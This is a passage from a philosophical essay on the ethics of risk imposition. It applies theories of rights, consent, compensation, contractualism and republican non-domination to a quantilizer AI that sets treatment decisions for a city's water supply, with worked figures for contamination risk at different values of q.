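Perhaps the right covers only chances above some threshold t. Smith, in *Probability, Normalcy and the Right against Risk Imposition*, uses 1 in 500,000 for the sake of argument. The 0.01-quantilizer would respect that threshold, since no resident's chance of death can exceed one in a million. The 0.001-quantilizer might not, because its ceiling is 1 in 100,000. If the operators' decisions give each resident a chance p of dying, the bound guarantees that a quantilizer respects the threshold only when

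p/q ≤ t, which is the same as q ≥ p/t.

If p is one in 100 million, q must be at least 0.005. Taylor's theorem gives the factor 1/q but not the value of p. If the operators were three times as likely to contaminate the water as the designers believed, a resident's chance of death could reach 3 in a million. The theorem would still hold, but the quantilizer could infringe the residents' rights.

Nozick doubted that a theory of rights could contain such a threshold. In the tradition he was defending, stealing even a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights. If even the smallest certain loss counts, it is hard to see why some chances of loss should be too small to count. Hansson grants that a theory may treat a small chance of a great harm differently from the certainty of a small one. But he thinks the analogy still matters, because the theory protects people's rights against one another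 so strictly that it gives no basis for drawing a line. Regulators do use cut-offs from outside the theory, but that doesn't show that a right begins there.

McKerlie (1986), in *Rights and Risk*, thinks that Nozick's argument can be answered but that theories of rights still cannot handle risk satisfactorily. In these theories, the test of an action is whether it infringes the claims of any individual, so an agent can avoid infringing anyone's rights by spreading a large risk thinly over many people. McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, adapts an example of McKerlie's to illustrate this. A man wants to get rid of a poisonous chemical cheaply. If he dumps it in a pond, one neighbour will have a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying. If he pours it into a river, a million people downstream will each have a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of dying. If a risk must exceed some threshold between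 these two figures to infringe a right, only using the pond infringes one. Yet the expected number of deaths from using the river is one, and if the individual chances are independent, there is a 63% probability that somebody dies.

The numbers in the river case are the same as those for the 0.01-quantilizer at its ceiling. But deaths from the river would probably come one or two at a time, while contamination of the city's supply would kill 10,000 people at once. Both cases fall on the same side of any threshold on each person's chance of dying.

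A risk threshold does even worse with the three risks compared earlier. A threshold of 1 in 500,000 would forbid the system whose every decision might kill a maintenance worker but permit the one that might end humanity, because the second system would expose each of 10 billion people to only a one-in-10-billion chance of death.

McKerlie also mentions a series of acts that each fall below the threshold but together put one person at high risk. The water system makes many decisions, so it matters whether the threshold applies to each decision or to the choice to install the system.

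### A right that can give way

McCarthy's solution is to have no threshold. He argues that everyone has a right that others not impose any risk of harm on them, however small, but that others may infringe this right for a good enough reason. He compares it with a property right. Suppose someone suddenly needs a drug to stay alive, and a neighbour who is away has plenty of it. Taking a little infringes the neighbour's rights but is clearly permissible. It would not be permissible if the neighbour also needed the drug to survive, or if the taker only wanted a little pleasure. Following the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, McCarthy holds that the good done must outweigh the burden on the person whose right is infringed, probably by a wide margin.

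McCarthy measures the burden of a risk by its expected harm. By this measure, ordinary driving needs very little justification. Speeding needs more, though taking a badly injured person to hospital may justify it. Exposing someone to high levels of radiation is such a burden that normally no amount of good would justify it.

On this measure, the 0.01-quantilizer can increase the burden on each resident a hundredfold. The amplification factor therefore gives the city some idea of how much more good it has to show, but it doesn't measure how much good the quantilizer does or who receives it. McCarthy suggests at least one person may also have to gain more than the person at risk loses. If the savings on pumping and disinfectant come to a few cents per household, perhaps nobody in the city gains that much. He also thinks that when an act infringes a million people's rights, their claims may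 combine into a stronger objection, though he admits nobody has a settled theory of how rights add up.

Stockholm University's *Towards a Risk-sensitive Account of Moral Rights*, a research proposal, builds on McCarthy's approach but objects to measuring the burden by expected harm alone, because people differ in how much they mind risk. It proposes that the strength of a right should depend on how much its holder values what the right protects, and that the holder's attitude to risk is evidence of this. A resident who dreads being poisoned would then have a stronger claim than a neighbour who worries little about it. The city could not easily respect the difference, since both drink from the same mains and the system has one value of q for everyone.

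Smith finds it jarring that a right could count for as little as it does on McCarthy's view. Making toast carries a minute chance of starting a fire that kills the person next door. On McCarthy's view, it therefore infringes the neighbour's rights, but the pleasure of eating toast is enough to justify the infringement. McCarthy doesn't think that recognising trivial infringements would weaken people's respect for rights, and suspects that people currently take very small risks to very large numbers of people too lightly. That suspicion is hard to accept in the case of toast, but it seems reasonable for a water system serving a million people.

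### Paying for the risk

Someone who takes the neighbour's drug owes the neighbour compensation, even though taking it was permissible. McCarthy holds that imposing a risk creates a similar duty, and describes two ways to meet it. Under the Direct Payment Rule, the person who imposes the risk pays everyone exposed to it. Under the Natural Lottery Rule, that person fully compensates only those who are harmed. He argues that a guarantee of full compensation for harm is itself compensation for bearing the risk, because the person exposed will be no worse off whatever happens.

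He concludes that most risky activities fall under the Natural Lottery Rule, largely because it is much easier to follow. For a 1 in 10,000 risk of harm, the Direct Payment Rule requires payment 10,000 times as often. It also requires everyone to know the probability of harm. The Natural Lottery Rule doesn't, so it would suit the designers of a quantilizer, who can calculate the amplification factor but may not know the probability it multiplies.

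The Natural Lottery Rule does not work for death. McCarthy's argument requires compensation to leave the victim no worse off, and no payment can do that for someone who has died. The city also might not be able to pay the families. If it owed $10 million for each death, contamination that killed 10,000 people would leave it owing $100 billion, or about $101,000 for every survivor, and after an extinction nobody would be left to pay or be paid.

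The remaining option is to pay residents directly. At the same $10 million per death, a one-in-a-million chance of death is worth $10. If the city had to pay for the worst case the bound allows, it would owe each resident $10 per decision, or $10 million in all, compared with $100,000 when the human operators decide. A single decision about doses and pressures is unlikely to save the additional $9.9 million. Raising q to 0.1 would reduce the total to $1 million. Direct payment would therefore give the designers a strong reason to choose a larger q, but only if they had a reliable figure for the base chance.

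As a general rule, though, requiring compensation for risk brings back the problem of paralysis. Drivers would owe a tiny sum to every pedestrian they passed, and working out who was owed what would cost far more than the sums themselves. People could avoid this only by not imposing the risks, which is what a strict right would require.

### Doing without a right against risk

McCarthy reports that Thomson rejected a general right against risk. She thought that a theory of rights should preferably not count the tiny risk that a driver imposes on someone by driving past as an infringement, and she noted that people rarely owe compensation for a risk that harmed nobody. She also rejected a right against high risks only.

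If she is correct, the city infringes nobody's rights when the quantilizer leaves the water clean, which happens in at least 9,999 out of 10,000 draws. If a draw contaminates the supply, the city infringes the rights of the people killed. Running the system might still have been wrong in either case, for example because of the expected deaths or because the risk fell unfairly on one district. The residents would have to rely on moral reasons like these, and they might lose something by it. According to the proposal from Stockholm University, claims to self-defence and compensation rest on rights, so showing that an act is impermissible doesn't settle whether the people exposed may resist it or demand compensation.

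Smith describes a case that is hard to explain without such a right. A man plays Russian roulette on a sleeping person, and the gun does not fire. The sleeper is unharmed and never feels fear. Still, no amount of pleasure could have justified the act, a bystander could have used force to prevent it, and the state could punish the man for it. These are typical signs that someone has infringed a right, and the only right that seems to fit is one against the risk itself.

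A sceptic might answer that risk is only a measure of ignorance. *Risk and Rights* (Steigleder 2012) discusses Stephen Perry's version of this argument. Suppose a toxin makes a quarter of exposed workers ill and affects only those with a particular constitution. Each worker either has that constitution or does not, so "25%" describes the group rather than anything that happens to an individual.

Steigleder agrees that claims about risk reflect the limits of what people know, but he thinks rights have to apply within those limits. In his example, two people find a pistol, and neither knows whether it is loaded. One aims it at the other and pulls the trigger, and it turns out to be empty. There was never any danger, but the person holding the pistol should not have pulled the trigger, because a reasonable person would have had to assume that it might be loaded. The same reasoning applies to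 a quantilizer whose top 1% happens to contain no action that would contaminate the water. The residents have a complaint as long as the designers have no way of knowing this.

### Roulette and toast

Smith accepts that people have a right against being put at high risk, but thinks probability is the wrong way to measure that risk. Suppose the man playing roulette picks his gun at random from 100,000 six-chambered revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet. The sleeper's chance of death is now 1 in 600,000, below the threshold of 1 in 500,000. With enough revolvers, that chance could be lower than the chance of dying because a neighbour makes toast. Smith thinks the roulette would still infringe the sleeper's rights, though making toast would not.

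McCarthy attributes the difference to intention, since a roulette player means to impose the risk and a person making toast does not. Smith replies with the example of a man whose toaster is broken. Someone offers him toast if he plays the 100,000-revolver game on a stranger, and he agrees, wanting only the toast. His intentions are harmless enough, but what he does is hardly better than playing for the thrill. The city doesn't want to poison anybody either, so if Smith is right, its good intentions do little to excuse the risk.

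He proposes instead that the right protects people against harms that would be a normal result of an action. As in his account of negligible risks, a result is abnormal if it would need a special explanation. A death from making toast would need one, such as faulty wiring or a gas leak, but a death from Russian roulette would not, however many revolvers there were, because the bullet had to be in one of the chambers.

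A quantilizer resembles the roulette player, because drawing a contaminating action from its top 1% would need no special explanation either. Changing q would help only if it removed every such action from the selection. Setting q to 1 would not do this, because the system would then draw from the whole base distribution. Oddly, the human operators might respect the residents' rights, because a poisoning by one of them would need explaining, while a machine that reproduced their probabilities exactly might violate those rights.

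Smith's theory suggests a different remedy. He imagines that a high fence and penalties for trespassing keep people away from the poisoned river. Someone downstream would then die only if something unusual happened, so pouring in the chemical might infringe nobody's rights. Similarly, the city could install an independent sensor that shuts off contaminated water. A death would then require the sensor to fail, and that failure would need an explanation.

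But Smith allows that enough people might climb the fence to keep the probability of a death at the original 63%. He accepts that his theory could then favour the river over the pond, and says that anyone who finds this unacceptable will need something besides a right against risk to explain why. He also suggests that normality might matter because a person is not fully responsible for a death their action led to when it also depended on some independent fault. That is persuasive for a householder with bad wiring that nobody could have known about, but less so for a city that chose the sensor and could have bought a better one. Smith mentions that people might have both a right against abnormally easy harm and a right against a high probability of harm, in which case the designers would need the sensor as well as a figure for p.

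### When the possible harm is catastrophic

Unlike these theories, Steigleder's gives special weight to the fact that 10,000 people might die together. He starts from two principles: people have a right not to be exposed to risks of relevant harm without sufficient reason, and a right, within limits, to act in ways that put others at risk. A general ban on risk would violate the second principle, because it would certainly restrict people's freedom in order to prevent harms that may never happen.

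He therefore divides risks by whether a general ban or a general permission would damage people's rights more. Risks to freedom, or F-risks, are generally allowed. They include risks of minor or fully compensable harm, such as drinking coffee while reading a borrowed book, provided the reader can afford to replace it. They also include risks of death to individuals if the person imposing the risk can control it, as a careful driver can. All other risks are risks to well-being, or W-risks, and nobody may impose these without a sufficient reason. A risk that could harm a great many people is a W-risk even if it appears controllable.

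Contamination of the water supply is a W-risk on nearly every count. It would kill thousands, no payment could make up for it, and the designers cannot control it as a driver controls a car, because they do not know which actions are dangerous. Choosing q limits how often a disaster may happen but does not help anyone foresee it. Lowering the probability would not make it an F-risk, so the city needs a sufficient reason for imposing the risk at any value of q.

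Steigleder names three reasons that can justify imposing such a risk. The first is the informed and voluntary agreement of the people affected, which a city could hardly get from each of a million residents. The second is that other people's more important rights are at stake. When lives are risked to save other lives, he accepts this reason only in emergencies, not for practices that impose such a risk permanently. The third is that the risk is unavoidable because it belongs to a practice that protects people from greater risks. The practice must leave everyone affected better protected overall, and society must look after those who are harmed.

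A public water supply easily meets this last condition, since going without one would be far more dangerous, but that does not justify every way of running it. Steigleder similarly argues that the need for financial markets does not excuse every risk that traders impose on outsiders. To justify replacing the human operators with a 0.01-quantilizer, the city would have to show that the change reduced other dangers to each resident by at least as much as it added, which could be up to 0.99 in a million per decision. The system's utility function rewards only steady pressure and low cost, so any such reduction would be accidental.

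Steigleder concedes that this condition is hard to apply and open to abuse. His view also depends heavily on the idea of control. He classes careful driving as an F-risk because drivers who take proper care can be sufficiently sure of not killing anyone, but even careful drivers sometimes kill people. A defender of the quantilizer could say that keeping the chance of disaster to 1 in 10,000 is also a form of control. Steigleder would have to answer that the number of possible victims makes the difference. That is plausible, but he doesn't say how many victims it takes.

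### Justifying the risk to the person who bears it

Hansson's less detailed view is that each person has a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk through the actions of others, meaning a right that stands unless something overrides it. He calls the question of when others may override it the exemption problem. His answer requires the risk to be part of a fair social system that works to the advantage of the person exposed.

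Even without that answer, starting from a right not to be exposed to risk changes what the city has to justify. Ordinary risk analysis would require good reasons for accepting the risk itself. Hansson would require good reasons for exposing a particular person to it, given her own claim to fair treatment. Suppose the city tells her that a decision by the quantilizer is at most 100 times as likely to kill her as one by the human operators. This is true of her personally, because the theorem limits each individual's chance of death. But the ratio alone gives her no reason to accept the increase. She would need to know how large the chance is and what she gets in return.

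The answer may depend on where she lives. A threshold of 1 in 500,000 would permit the earlier case in which the district with old pipes bore all the risk, because each person there had a one-in-a-million chance of death. Hansson's approach would require the city to explain to the district's residents why they bear all the risk when every household shares the savings.

A prima facie right decides very few cases until someone specifies what overrides it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that social life would be impossible unless people could override this one quite often. But the right does mean that the designers must justify the risk, and the resident does not have to prove that the quantilizer is too dangerous. If the designers have no defensible figure for the base chance of contamination, they cannot tell her how large a risk they want her to bear, and her right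 still holds.

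## Have the people exposed agreed to the risk, or could they?

People can waive their rights. If a resident had agreed to let the quantilizer run her water supply, knowing what it might do, she could hardly complain later that nobody was entitled to put her at risk. The city could ask for her agreement, or infer it from the risks she already lives with. If neither works, it could argue that she has no good reason to refuse.

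### Asking a patient and asking a city

Medicine is the usual model for consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, medical practice shifted during the 20th century from trusting the doctor's judgment to putting patients in charge of their own care. In research on human subjects, the consent requirement gained support in reaction to abuses. The Nuremberg Code, a response to Nazi experiments, made the subject's voluntary consent essential.

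Consent works for a patient because nearly all the risk of an operation is hers, and her refusal doesn't stop other patients from having it. But the city can't send one kind of water to households that accept the quantilizer and another to those that prefer human operators, so a single refusal would decide the matter for everyone. Even if each of a million residents had only a one-in-a-million chance of refusing, the probability that all of them would agree is about 37%. The city would also have to decide whom to ask, since children, visitors and future residents will all drink the water.

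Hansson concludes that requiring actual consent would let people veto one another's driving and coal fires, and lead to what he calls a "society of stalemates". In the water supply example, residents who distrust machines could veto the quantilizer, while others could veto the operators because they distrust them.

A referendum would break the stalemate, but a majority vote isn't consent. A surgeon may not operate on a patient without the patient's consent just because most of the ward voted for it. A losing minority may have good reasons to accept the result of a fair vote, but those are reasons to obey democratic decisions and don't show that the minority agreed to the risk.

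An engineer's choice of q is further still from consent. *Embedded Agency* suggests choosing an acceptable level of expected error and setting q to match, but it matters who finds that level acceptable. In *Fallacies of risk*, Hansson (2004) describes the technocratic fallacy of arguing that scientists should decide whether to accept a danger because measuring it is a scientific question. Knowing how large a risk is doesn't qualify anyone to accept it for other people. The engineer can work out that q = 0.01 allows up to a hundredfold increase in expected cost. Whether cheaper water is worth that increase is a question of values, and even an engineer who drinks the same water can answer it only for himself.

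Residents may also have good reason to doubt the designers' figures. In the talk *Seven Myths of Risk*, Hansson (2000) pointed out that for people outside a field, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the risk. Suppose a resident hears that the operators have a one-in-a-million chance of contaminating the supply, but thinks there is a 1% chance that the true figure is one in a thousand. Her own estimate should be about 11 in a million, and roughly nine-tenths of it comes from the possibility of error. If she agreed to the official figure, she would be agreeing to a much smaller risk than the one she has reason to expect.

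### The risks people already live with

A defender of the quantilizer might say that residents accepted its risks long ago. They have always drunk water that human operators treat, knowing that operators make mistakes. The base distribution describes those same operators, so the quantilizer can only do things the operators might have done anyway. By continuing to drink the water, residents have tacitly agreed to the risk of any of those actions.

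Drinking the water is weak evidence that residents agree to the risk, because refusing is hard. A resident who objects has to buy bottled water, dig a well or move away, and most people would put up with a lot before doing any of these. Hansson also distinguishes the risks people accept from acceptable ones. Residents might tolerate a poor water system because nobody has offered them a better one.

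Even if they willingly accept the operators' risk, it doesn't follow that they accept the quantilizer's. Hansson uses the name "sheer size fallacy" for the argument that because people accept one risk, they should also accept another that is smaller. For example, someone may tell a factory's neighbours that its chemicals are less dangerous than lightning, but nobody is choosing between the chemicals and lightning. A comparison of risks can directly guide a decision only if the things compared are alternatives in that decision, so regulators should compare a pesticide with other pesticides, or with ways of doing without one. Hansson adds that people usually accept a risk only as part of a package that includes its benefits.

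Telling residents that a one-in-a-million chance of death is lower than many risks of daily life would be this fallacy, since they can't give up driving in exchange for safer water. Comparing the quantilizer with the human operators is legitimate, because the city can choose between them, but the comparison counts against the quantilizer, whose risk may be 100 times as large. Even if residents have accepted the operators' risk, that doesn't mean they have accepted a much larger one.

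Residents tolerate the possibility that an operator will misread a gauge and under-treat the water because it hardly ever happens. That tolerance doesn't extend to a quantilizer that could under-treat the water more often, even though every action it might take is one an operator might take. Residents already get a water supply in return for the small risk they accept under the operators. The quantilizer adds only some savings, so the savings have to justify all the added risk. Tacit acceptance gives the most support to a quantilizer with q = 1, which leaves the risk unchanged but does no better than the operators.

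*Fallacies of risk* (Curry 2013), a blog post that reproduces much of Hansson's article, adds that each of these fallacies has a converse. A resident can't reject the quantilizer just because people have refused some smaller risk elsewhere. Those people may have refused it because it brought them no benefit, or because they had a safer way to get what it offered.

### Agreement that nobody could reasonably refuse

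The city could ask whether any resident would have a good reason not to agree, instead of asking whether residents have agreed. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon based his moral theory, contractualism, on a question of this kind. He holds that an action is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it (Endörfer 2025, *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*).

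People can reasonably reject a principle only for personal reasons, such as its effect on their own well-being or status, so the small complaints of many people never add up to a large one. They also can't reasonably reject a principle for burdening them if every alternative would burden someone else much more. Endörfer's example is killing a man named Bob to spare ten million people slight discomfort, which is wrong because Bob's complaint is far stronger than any one of theirs. A complaint must rest on the reasons that people in a given position normally have, not on those of a particular individual, so a stubborn neighbour can't veto a principle.

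This test is easy to apply if everyone knows what an action will do. For risky actions, ex ante contractualists such as Johann Frick, Aaron James and Rahul Kumar judge each person's complaint by that person's prospects before the action is taken. They discount a possible harm by how unlikely it is. James gives the example of allowing ambulances to ignore ordinary traffic rules. This exposes everyone to some danger, but everyone has a good chance of needing an ambulance one day, so the exemption improves each person's prospects.

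Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out Frick's main argument. A virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child, independently, a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. Suppose a healthy life is worth 10, a life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. If there were only one child, the first vaccine would have an expected value of 8 and the second 9.99, so anyone who cared about that child would choose the second. The same is true of each of the million children. Although about 1,000 of them will die, the doctors can tell every child that they chose the vaccine that gave that child the best prospects. Frick concludes that we should choose an option if it gives everyone better prospects than any alternative.

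The quantilizer's guarantee suits this approach well, because it covers each person separately. If p is again a resident's chance of dying from one of the operators' decisions, the quantilizer adds no more than p(1/q − 1). If V is the value of what a person loses by dying, each resident's prospects are sure to be at least as good as before if each gains at least

p × (1/q − 1) × V

from the decision. With p at one in 100 million, the table gives this minimum in two forms. One uses the earlier figure of $10 million per death, and the other the remaining life of someone who expects to live another 40 years.

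| q | Most that the quantilizer adds to each resident's chance of death | Minimum benefit to each resident, in money | Minimum benefit, in time alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $0 | none |
| 0.1 | 0.09 in a million | $0.90 | 2 minutes |
| 0.01 | 0.99 in a million | $9.90 | 21 minutes |
| 0.001 | 9.99 in a million | $99.90 | 3.5 hours |

If a decision saves each resident only five cents, the guarantee supports only values of q of about 0.67 or more. At q = 0.67, a quantilizer discards only the worst third of what the operators might do. The true risk may be far below the limit, which would justify a smaller q, but the theorem can't show that the risk is that low.

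The result depends on what the city compares the quantilizer with. Nearly everyone is better off with a risky water supply than with none. But Yunmeng Cai, whom Endörfer quotes, argues that people can reasonably reject a risk if a lower one would achieve a similar benefit. The human operators supply the same water at a lower risk, so the city should compare the quantilizer with them.

Prospects may also improve for some people and worsen for others. Frick calls such cases competitive, and ex ante contractualists settle them by the strongest individual complaint. This can favour the quantilizer. Suppose that residents save almost nothing but the owner of a bottling plant would save $1,000 per decision. If money measures the burdens fairly, the owner's complaint against keeping the human operators is about 100 times as strong as any resident's complaint against the quantilizer. Ex ante contractualists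 don't add up the residents' complaints, although together they come to $9.9 million. McKerlie's objection to theories of rights applies here too, since one person may gain by imposing a small risk on each of a million others.

A risk of extinction shows the same weakness on a larger scale. With q = 0.01, the earlier system that might kill 10 billion people has at most a one in 10 billion chance of doing so. At $10 million per death, a benefit worth a tenth of a cent to each person alive would compensate them for the added risk. On this view, the loss of all later generations doesn't count, because nobody can complain of it personally. Many people would see this as a reason to doubt that only complaints about individual prospects matter.

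### When someone is bound to lose

Other contractualists object that prospects depend on what people happen to know. Rüger imagines a villain who has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes and makes a bystander choose where the villain will shoot. If he fires at the one box of ordinary glass, he will kill Zeta, the hostage inside. If he fires at the other 25, their thick glass will stop the bullets but shatter, disfiguring the occupants and leaving each with a life worth 9.5 out of 10. A contractualist will save Zeta, because death is far worse than any one disfigurement.

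If the boxes are opaque, nobody knows who is in the ordinary one, and each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being there. Each hostage's expected well-being is about 9.62 if the villain fires at the ordinary box and about 9.52 if he fires at the others. An ex ante contractualist therefore has to let the person in the ordinary box die. Rüger can't see why covering the boxes should make that right.

The city could be in a similar position. In the earlier example with 100 districts, the quantilizer gave the 10,000 people in the district with old pipes a one-in-a-million chance of death, and put no one else at risk. If old maintenance records would identify that district but nobody has read them, each resident of the city has a 1 in 100 chance of living there. Everyone's chance of death is then one in 100 million, the same as under the human operators, and even a tiny saving would justify using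 the quantilizer. Once someone reads the records, the residents of that district need $9.90 each, so a city that wants to save money has a reason to leave the records unread.

Frick has a partial answer. In a related case, he allows doctors to use a vaccine that will certainly fail some children if finding out which ones would be very expensive. He would justify this to each child by appealing to reasonable limits on what the doctors can be expected to spend on finding out. This reasoning might excuse a city that would have to analyse every action its operators could take, but it would not excuse one that refused to open a filing cabinet. The main attraction of a quantilizer is that designers don't have to identify the dangerous actions, so ex ante contractualists need some view about how hard the designers should have tried to identify them.

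*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes instead to discount complaints only for objective risk, never for ignorance. The hostage in the ordinary box would then have the full complaint against death, because nothing about that box is left to chance. The quantilizer's designers may not know which actions rank in the top 1%, but the ranking already determines which ones do, so only the draw could be a matter of chance. The residents with old pipes would therefore have a complaint based on a one-in-a-million risk, whether or not anyone had read the records. But ordinary software produces "random" numbers by a fixed calculation, and a strict version of this view might allow no discount for those either. Rüger doubts that objective chances exist, and thinks a moral theory is much less attractive if it depends on them.

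Ex post contractualists drop the discount when they can foresee that somebody will be harmed. Endörfer quotes Sophia Reibetanz, who holds that if a principle will harm someone, that person has a complaint based on the full harm, even if nobody can yet say who it is. The usual objection is that this forbids too much. Suppose ten million people who never fly live under flight paths, and each has a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of serious injury from falling debris. About ten of them will be injured, and each will lose more than any passenger would by not flying, so on this view air travel would have to stop. *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018) argues that the ex post view is still a live option, and considers how its defenders can best respond.

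The ex post view's implications for the water supply are less clear. Endörfer counts a harm as foreseeable if each of n people has roughly a 1/n chance of suffering it, and treats this as equivalent to at least one person being nearly certain to suffer it. The two conditions are at least close if the risks are independent, but they differ greatly in the water supply case. At the ceiling, each of a million residents has a one-in-a-million chance of dying, but the chance that anyone dies is only 1 in 10,000, because the deaths would all happen together. Endörfer seems to have near-certainty in mind, and by that standard the contamination is not foreseeable from a single decision. The ex post view would then forbid a system that kills one worker with every decision, but not necessarily one that has a small chance of killing 10,000 people or everyone. Endörfer notes that ex post contractualists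 disagree about how to discount harms that are not foreseeable.

### What compensation can do

Compensation makes the ex post view less restrictive, and Endörfer thinks it also shows what is wrong with the ex ante view. He uses Kumar's case of Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm to falling debris. The people under the flight paths could have been offered one of two schemes. The first pays $500,000, enough to make up for the injury, to anyone the debris hits. The second pays everyone at risk 50 cents and nothing more, even if the debris hits them.

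If the chance of injury is one in a million, the insurance and the flat payment have the same expected value. A risk-neutral person has no reason to prefer the insurance, and would have a reason to prefer the flat payment if it rose to a dollar. Ex ante contractualists, who consider only people's prospects, can't reject a scheme that leaves Jeb with one arm and a dollar, which Endörfer calls callous.

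They might reply that people still have a duty to help someone badly hurt. Endörfer answers with a dilemma. If the duty is generous enough to leave Jeb as well off as $500,000 would, ex post contractualists can rely on it too, and can also permit air travel. If it only covers a ride to hospital, the callousness remains. Another reply is that most people are risk-averse and would prefer insurance. Endörfer doubts that this always works, because they would still choose a flat payment if it were somewhat larger. He grants that paying it to everyone might cost far more in total. But if many people share the cost, perhaps none of them has a strong individual complaint.

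On the ex post view, Jeb has no complaint once he has been fully compensated, and air travel can go on. But nothing can compensate someone for death. Endörfer allows risks of death only when it is not close to certain that anyone will die, or when the practice prevents more deaths than it causes, as when speeding ambulances kill one person but save two. A quantilizer at its ceiling of one expected death per decision could meet the second condition only if it also saved about that many lives compared with the operators.

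A promise to pay victims' families is worth less the larger the disaster is. If a contamination killed 900,000 of the million residents, the city would owe $90 million for each survivor, and many of the families would have died too. A national government or a foreign insurer could help after the loss of one city, but not after a disaster that destroyed them too. Designers who wanted to rely on compensation would have to limit the system to harms that somebody could repair.

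For the worst disasters, people could only be paid in advance. Endörfer's charge of callousness is weaker here, because it depends on withholding help that Jeb could have used, and nobody can help the dead. But he also argues that payment can't justify everything. In his example, someone loads five of a gun's six chambers, fires once at a stranger's legs and pays in full for any injury. This is wrong however much the person pays, because people can object to being treated that way as well as to being hurt. Residents might have a similar objection if their city sent each of them $10 and then switched on the quantilizer without asking anyone.

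### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson proposes a condition that requires neither consent nor payment, and he reaches it by correcting simpler ones. A rule that only compared total benefits with total risks would permit the polluting factory in his example. A rule that required the benefit to go to the person at risk would forbid car traffic, because a stranger's driving does nothing for the pedestrians it endangers. One solution is to let people exchange risks. Others may drive near a pedestrian because she may drive near them, and they are all better off than if nobody drove.

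That permits only exchanges of the same risk. Hansson imagines a woman who lives near a factory whose product she never uses, but who uses a product made in a distant factory. Some of the distant factory's neighbours may use what the nearby one makes. Through longer chains of this kind, people exchange many different risks and benefits. He therefore allows any risk that is part of a social system of risk-taking, if the system works to the exposed person's advantage.

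Being to everyone's advantage isn't enough, because a system could meet that condition while keeping one class safe and comfortable and giving another all the dangerous work, as long as the second class were slightly better off than they would be outside society. Hansson therefore adds that the system must be equitable, meaning that everyone at risk gets a fair share of its advantages. He presents this as a preliminary proposal that needs to be specified further.

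The water supply lacks the direct reciprocity that makes driving acceptable, because residents can't put anything in the designers' water. Designers who live elsewhere impose a risk without bearing any of it, while those who live in the city share the risk but also decide how large it is. Hansson's wider condition allows other risks to count as part of the exchange, such as the danger a resident poses to a designer by driving past his office. The exchange might even balance if we consider only each person's chance of death, but nothing residents do in their daily lives could kill 10,000 people at once.

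The answer depends largely on what the city counts as the system. If it counts the whole water supply, the quantilizer passes easily, because the water supply works to everyone's advantage. Hansson's remarks about fallacies suggest a stricter test. The city is choosing between the quantilizer and the human operators, so it should ask whether switching to the quantilizer works to each resident's advantage. This test requires benefits for each individual, much as ex ante contractualism does, and also requires the city to share those benefits fairly.

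The bottling plant's owner would not meet this condition, because one person would get nearly all the gains while a million others carried the risk. For the district with old pipes, an equal share of the savings is probably less than fair, and the city could start by spending the savings on new pipes. Hansson points out in *Seven Myths of Risk* that poor people often lose under both standard economics and standard risk analysis. Standard economics doesn't allow taking money from the rich to help the poor if the rich object, but standard risk analysis allows others to put the poor in danger if someone gains enough, even someone rich.

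### Power over other people's risks

A quantilizer might meet all these conditions only because its owner happened to choose a cautious value of q. Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, argue that it can be wrong for anyone to have that much power over other people's safety. One of their examples is Google's trials of self-driving cars in Chandler, Arizona. A car nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, and his mother complained in 2018: "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test". Maheshwari and Nyholm say that companies moved their trials to Arizona to avoid stricter safety rules in states such as California, and that nobody had to consult the local residents.

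Maheshwari and Nyholm think earlier accounts come close to explaining this complaint. James holds that people have an interest in avoiding risks outside their own control, and Kumar describes a drunk driver as taking other people's lives in his hands, but neither says enough about why it is bad for another person to have that control. Maheshwari and Nyholm draw their explanation from republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy that understands freedom as not being at anyone's mercy. The standard example is a slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes. The slave is still unfree because the master could interfere, even though he never does.

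On this view, a person dominates others if he can use power over them at will and with impunity. Maheshwari and Nyholm look for differences in power, dependence, and arbitrariness, meaning that those subject to the power have no control over its use. All three come in degrees. A swimming coach exposes pupils to some danger but doesn't dominate them if they can easily find another coach. People can object to being dominated even if nobody is hurt and interference is unlikely.

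Taylor's theorem doesn't protect residents from this kind of power, because it holds for every value of q, including one that the operator picks tomorrow. If the city changed q from 0.01 to 0.001, the ceiling on each resident's chance of death would rise from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000. The residents depend on the water and can't easily leave. If they also can't find out about the change or reverse it, they are in the position of the slave with the kind master, however careful the city has been so far.

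Public control would weaken this objection without making the water safer. Suppose an elected board set q after public hearings, published every proposed change, and had to defend its decisions in court if residents challenged them. With q at 0.01, the chance of contamination could still be 1 in 10,000 per decision, but the operator could no longer raise that chance at will and would face penalties for trying. This arrangement also fits Hansson's view that experts should investigate the facts and options, and the political process should make the decision.

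The board would also have to control the base distribution, because the ceiling depends on it as well as on q. Suppose the operator retrained its model of human conduct on records from less careful waterworks, and the base chance of contamination rose from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000. With q unchanged, the ceiling would rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. A board of ordinary citizens can understand q, which is a single number, but would need independent engineers to examine the base distribution. Maheshwari and Nyholm mention the technical nature of such decisions as one obstacle to people overseeing the risks they bear.

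Voting can also replace one form of domination with domination by a majority. The 10,000 residents with old pipes are 1% of the city, and would lose any vote in which the other 99% wanted cheaper water. They would need rights that a majority can't override, such as a limit on how much of the risk may fall on one district. For a system that might cause human extinction, even a well-designed city board would not be enough, because nearly everyone at risk would live outside the city and have no vote.

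## What happens when the system draws many times?

A board that sets q for the city's water system sets it for every decision the system goes on to make, and one year may contain thousands. At the 0.01-quantilizer's ceiling, each decision has a 1 in 10,000 chance of contaminating the supply. If the draws are independent and the system makes 1,000 decisions a year, the chance of at least one contamination during the year is

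1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000,

which is about 9.5%. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

| Decisions in a year | Human operators | Ceiling with q = 0.1 | Ceiling with q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
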